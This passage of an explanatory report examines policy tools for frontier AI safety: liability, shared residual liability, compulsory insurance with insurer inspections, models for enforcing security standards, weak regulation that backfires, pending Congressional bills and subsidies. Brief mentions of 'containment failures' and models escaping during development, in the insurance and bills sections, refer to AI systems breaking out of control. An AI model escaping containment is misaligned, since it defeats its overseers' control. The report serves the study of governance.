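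Trout used 2025 figures to assess which AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Trout was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness (being unable to pay the damages owed) is not the industry's main problem, at least for harms of that size.

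The simple calculation also leaves out what the owners would lose if the company went bankrupt. If the start-up's future profits were worth $30 billion, it would have $35 billion at stake, and the precaution would save it $280 million. It might then be more careful than society needs. But a start-up that fears running out of money more than causing an accident may spend even less on care than its assets would suggest. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in this position.

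No developer could pay for the worst catastrophes. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at an estimated $125 billion and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at an estimated $16 trillion. Friedman proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, the other developers should have to pay the rest, each according to how risky it is. The proposal is based on American guaranty associations, in which insurers cover the claims of a member that goes bankrupt.

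In the start-up example, five rivals would have to pay the remaining $15 billion. The start-up's precaution would save them $120 million a year in expected payments. The start-up would need another $60 million a year to make the precaution worthwhile, so the rivals could cover that gap and still come out $60 million ahead. They would also have a reason to inspect the start-up and share safety research with it. However, each might hope that the others would pay, so Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption that would let them agree on payment.

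Developers might take more risks if their rivals have to pay. Friedman's main answer is to make the rivals pay only after the developer responsible has spent everything it has. A developer close to a safety breakthrough might be worth saving from bankruptcy, so Friedman also considers making rivals pay earlier, perhaps as a loan.

A harder problem is measuring risk. Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power, model size and revenue. These mostly measure how big a developer is, so a careful company would pay as much as a careless one of the same size. The scheme also depends on ordinary liability law. If courts rarely find the first developer liable, the others face little risk of having to pay.

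### Insurers as inspectors

Insurance can make a judgment-proof company behave as if it could pay. Suppose the law requires the start-up to insure for the full $20 billion. If the insurer can see whether the start-up takes the precaution and charges only for expected losses, the premium would be $200 million a year without the precaution and $40 million with it. The start-up saves $160 million in premiums by spending $100 million, so it takes the precaution.

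The company would not buy this policy voluntarily, because without the precaution it would pay $200 million to cover a risk of which only $50 million falls on the company. Trout also argues for making insurance compulsory because confident founders tend to buy too little, and existing policies almost always exclude harms such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

Insurance also creates a danger known as moral hazard, which is that people take less care when someone else will pay. Trout's question in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is when insurers do enough to outweigh this. The answer depends on several conditions:

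- **The clients.** Insurers put more work into a few large companies than into thousands of small ones, because inspecting each client costs money.
- **The size of the risk.** An insurer can learn about small accidents from claims, but one catastrophe could ruin it, so it has to study the risk beforehand.
- **The insurer.** Specialists know the industry better, and mutuals, which belong to the companies they insure, have a direct interest in preventing losses.
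- **The competition.** If an insurer pays for safety research, a rival can insure the same clients for less. An insurer that covers the whole industry keeps the benefit.
- **The law.** When liability is unclear, insurers may find it cheaper to help clients avoid blame. Trout cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who kept damaging information from coming out.

Kunreuther and Heal give another reason to prefer a single insurer. Suppose protection costs 185 and the two firms have different insurers. If B does the minimum, A's insurer saves only 180 when A protects itself, so it cannot offer a large enough discount to persuade A. A single insurer could require both firms to protect themselves and would save 280 on each. But if protection cost 240, a firm would be better off dropping its insurance and relying on its rival's protection, so insurance would have to be compulsory.

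American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and bases its premiums partly on what the inspectors find. An AI insurer could work the same way and refuse to cover a developer that would not let its inspectors in. This would give it more power than an auditor whom the developer can replace.

Trout would require only the few most advanced developers to carry insurance, and only for named catastrophes, with at least about $2 billion of cover. Developers could not use captives, which are insurers that cover only the company that owns them. A law that required many companies to carry about $100 million of cover each, and allowed the usual exclusions, would achieve little.

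Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the amount covered for policies of a few hundred million dollars. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout expects insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million, so the government would have to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If the developers failed to form one, the government could make insurers share the risk.

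Trout works for a company that insures AI, so the proposal needs a sceptical reading. Trout acknowledges that insurers have failed badly with dangers they had not thought of, including the 11 September 2001 attacks and long business closures during the pandemic. Trout also limits the argument to accidents, because insurers struggle to reduce crime. An insurer might therefore have prevented some of the containment failures of 2026, but could do less about spies who steal weights or customers who misuse a model.

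### Four ways to enforce a security standard

A binding standard sets the level of protection directly. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch and colleagues studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries including chemicals, electricity and health care, then designed four governance models for AI.

| Model | Who has to take part | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
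|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Nobody | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but they fit the two-firm example well. Under the first model, the government could inspect developers, try to break into their systems, fine them and suspend their operations. Only this model could deal with the case where protection costs 300, because the firms would stay out of any voluntary scheme.

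With federal authorisation, a developer that falls short loses government business. If protection costs 240, losing business that brings in a profit of more than 60 has the same effect as a fine of that size. Authorisation has no effect on a developer that sells only to consumers.

Industry-led certification mainly lets developers see what their rivals are doing, which may be enough at 185. The fourth model makes protection cheaper. For example, government hackers could test a developer's defences, and officials could help vet its staff. Mitch and colleagues think the choice of model should depend on how dangerous AI is likely to become, and they recommend considering strict government standards if it could cause a catastrophe.

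### When a weak standard lowers safety

Even a standard that everyone obeys can make a product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a field such as medicine. The developer and the specialist agree in advance how to share the revenue, which rises with the product's safety. The developer works on safety first, and the specialist can then add more.

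In the simplest example, the product's revenue equals its level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If two companies share the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, the product's safety is 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

If a law requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.49, the developer can stop working on safety, because the specialist will have to reach 0.49 alone. The specialist still makes a profit of about 0.005, so it goes ahead. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

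The fall in safety can be larger. With these payoffs, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and a minimum of 0.38 would reduce it by about a quarter.

The problem disappears if the law covers both companies and sets a higher standard. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to agree to this without a law, but the specialist would have broken the agreement once the developer had done its share.

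Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* does not find that a legal minimum lowers safety. One reason is that the companies using the developer's AI respond differently. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist voluntarily adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done, so when the developer stops contributing, safety falls to the legal minimum. In Tsoy's model, the companies aim for a certain total level of safety and make up for whatever the developer leaves out. A legal minimum below that total changes nothing, and a higher one raises safety.

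The models also differ in when payment is settled. Tsoy's supplier negotiates its fee after it has done its safety training, so it earns less if it has done little. In the other model, the companies have already fixed the developer's share, so the developer can stop working on safety without losing its claim to half the revenue.

Which model is more realistic depends on whether the specialist can do the developer's job. A travel agency can give a chatbot its refund policy, but it probably cannot make the underlying model refuse to help with a biological weapon. For dangers like that, a law that binds only the businesses using AI would be a mistake. California's and New York's laws bind the developers, so this result doesn't count against them. Laufer and colleagues' model, like Tsoy's, leaves out races between rival developers.

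### Three bills before Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, none of which had become law. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in how they would change a developer's payoffs.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The government could block a sufficiently dangerous model, so a developer would have more to lose by building one, but it could still do only the minimum on everything else. Developers would also learn more about one another from evaluations, which would help most if the problem is a coordination game.

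Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would reduce the reward for rushing. In the earlier race for a prize of 600, skipping protection that cost 150 raised a firm's expected winnings by 60 because the firm could release first. If the regulator refused to approve unprotected models, that gain would disappear, and protection would again be a firm's better choice whatever its rivals did. But approval before release comes too late to prevent theft or escape during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

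The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would change the most. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so developers would bear some of the harm that now falls on others. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, making violations easier to detect. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. In Gan's race model, such limits reduce the risk far more than extra spending on safety does. Liability would still have little effect on a developer that could not pay, and "unintended actions" may not cover a customer's deliberate misuse of a model.

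### Making protection cheaper

In Kunreuther and Heal's model, a subsidy works like a fine, except that the government has to pay the subsidy when firms comply, while a firm that complies pays no fine.

If protection costs 150, any subsidy is wasted, because both firms would protect themselves anyway. At 185, a subsidy of just over 5 to one firm is enough, because that firm then protects itself whatever the other does, and the other follows without a subsidy. At 240, both firms need a subsidy. The first needs just over 60, and the second needs a little over 40 once the first is protected. A government that knows which game the firms are playing can therefore save a good deal of money.

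In the market that Tsoy studies, a subsidy for safety training should go to the businesses that use the model if they already do some training of their own, because subsidising them raises the total. If they leave it all to the supplier, the supplier should get the subsidy. Tsoy suggests that a tax on the industry could cover part of the cost. That would also answer the objection that taxpayers should not pay for security at some of the world's richest companies.

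Automation could lower the cost of protection without a subsidy. Part of that cost comes from proving that the company follows the security rules. Software, including AI, can check who has access to the weights, search logs for suspicious activity and draft incident reports. Suppose this proof accounts for 50 of the 240, and software reduces it to 5. Protection then costs 195, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Cheaper checks could also run all the time, which would make violations more likely to be caught and allow smaller fines.

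But software can far more easily check whether a company has an alarm than whether anyone will act on it. If every developer used the same compliance tool, they would also share its blind spots, much as several of them shared a faulty test environment.

### Small developers and foreign rivals

Like audits, most of these remedies have fixed costs that hurt small companies more. A $120 million insurance premium is more than the revenue of a company that takes in $100 million a year. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict standards could keep small companies out of the market. Liability has the opposite bias, because it deters companies with few assets less than rich ones.

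Lawmakers usually deal with this by exempting developers below a certain size, as California does. The exemption keeps the market open, but it becomes riskier as dangerous capabilities get cheaper to build. Friedman gives the example of a rule that covers only models above a certain size, which would miss smaller models once they became equally dangerous. A rule based on what a model can do would avoid this, but the government would have to test small developers' models to know which ones the rule covered.

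Foreign developers are harder to regulate. In the earlier example, six developers each have a 20 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year. A law that made four of them completely safe would cut the chance of at least one failure from 74 to 36 per cent, even if it could not reach the other two. But it may do much less against theft if one of those two has an equally good model and poor security.

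Strict rules could also slow domestic developers and help competitors in countries such as China, as Mitch and colleagues point out. This objection applies most to rules that delay research or releases. It applies less to rules that require better protection of model weights, because that protection also makes the weights harder for foreign rivals to steal. A government can apply its rules to any foreign company that wants to sell in its market, as the EU does, but it has little power over a developer that sells nothing there or a model whose weights anyone can already download.
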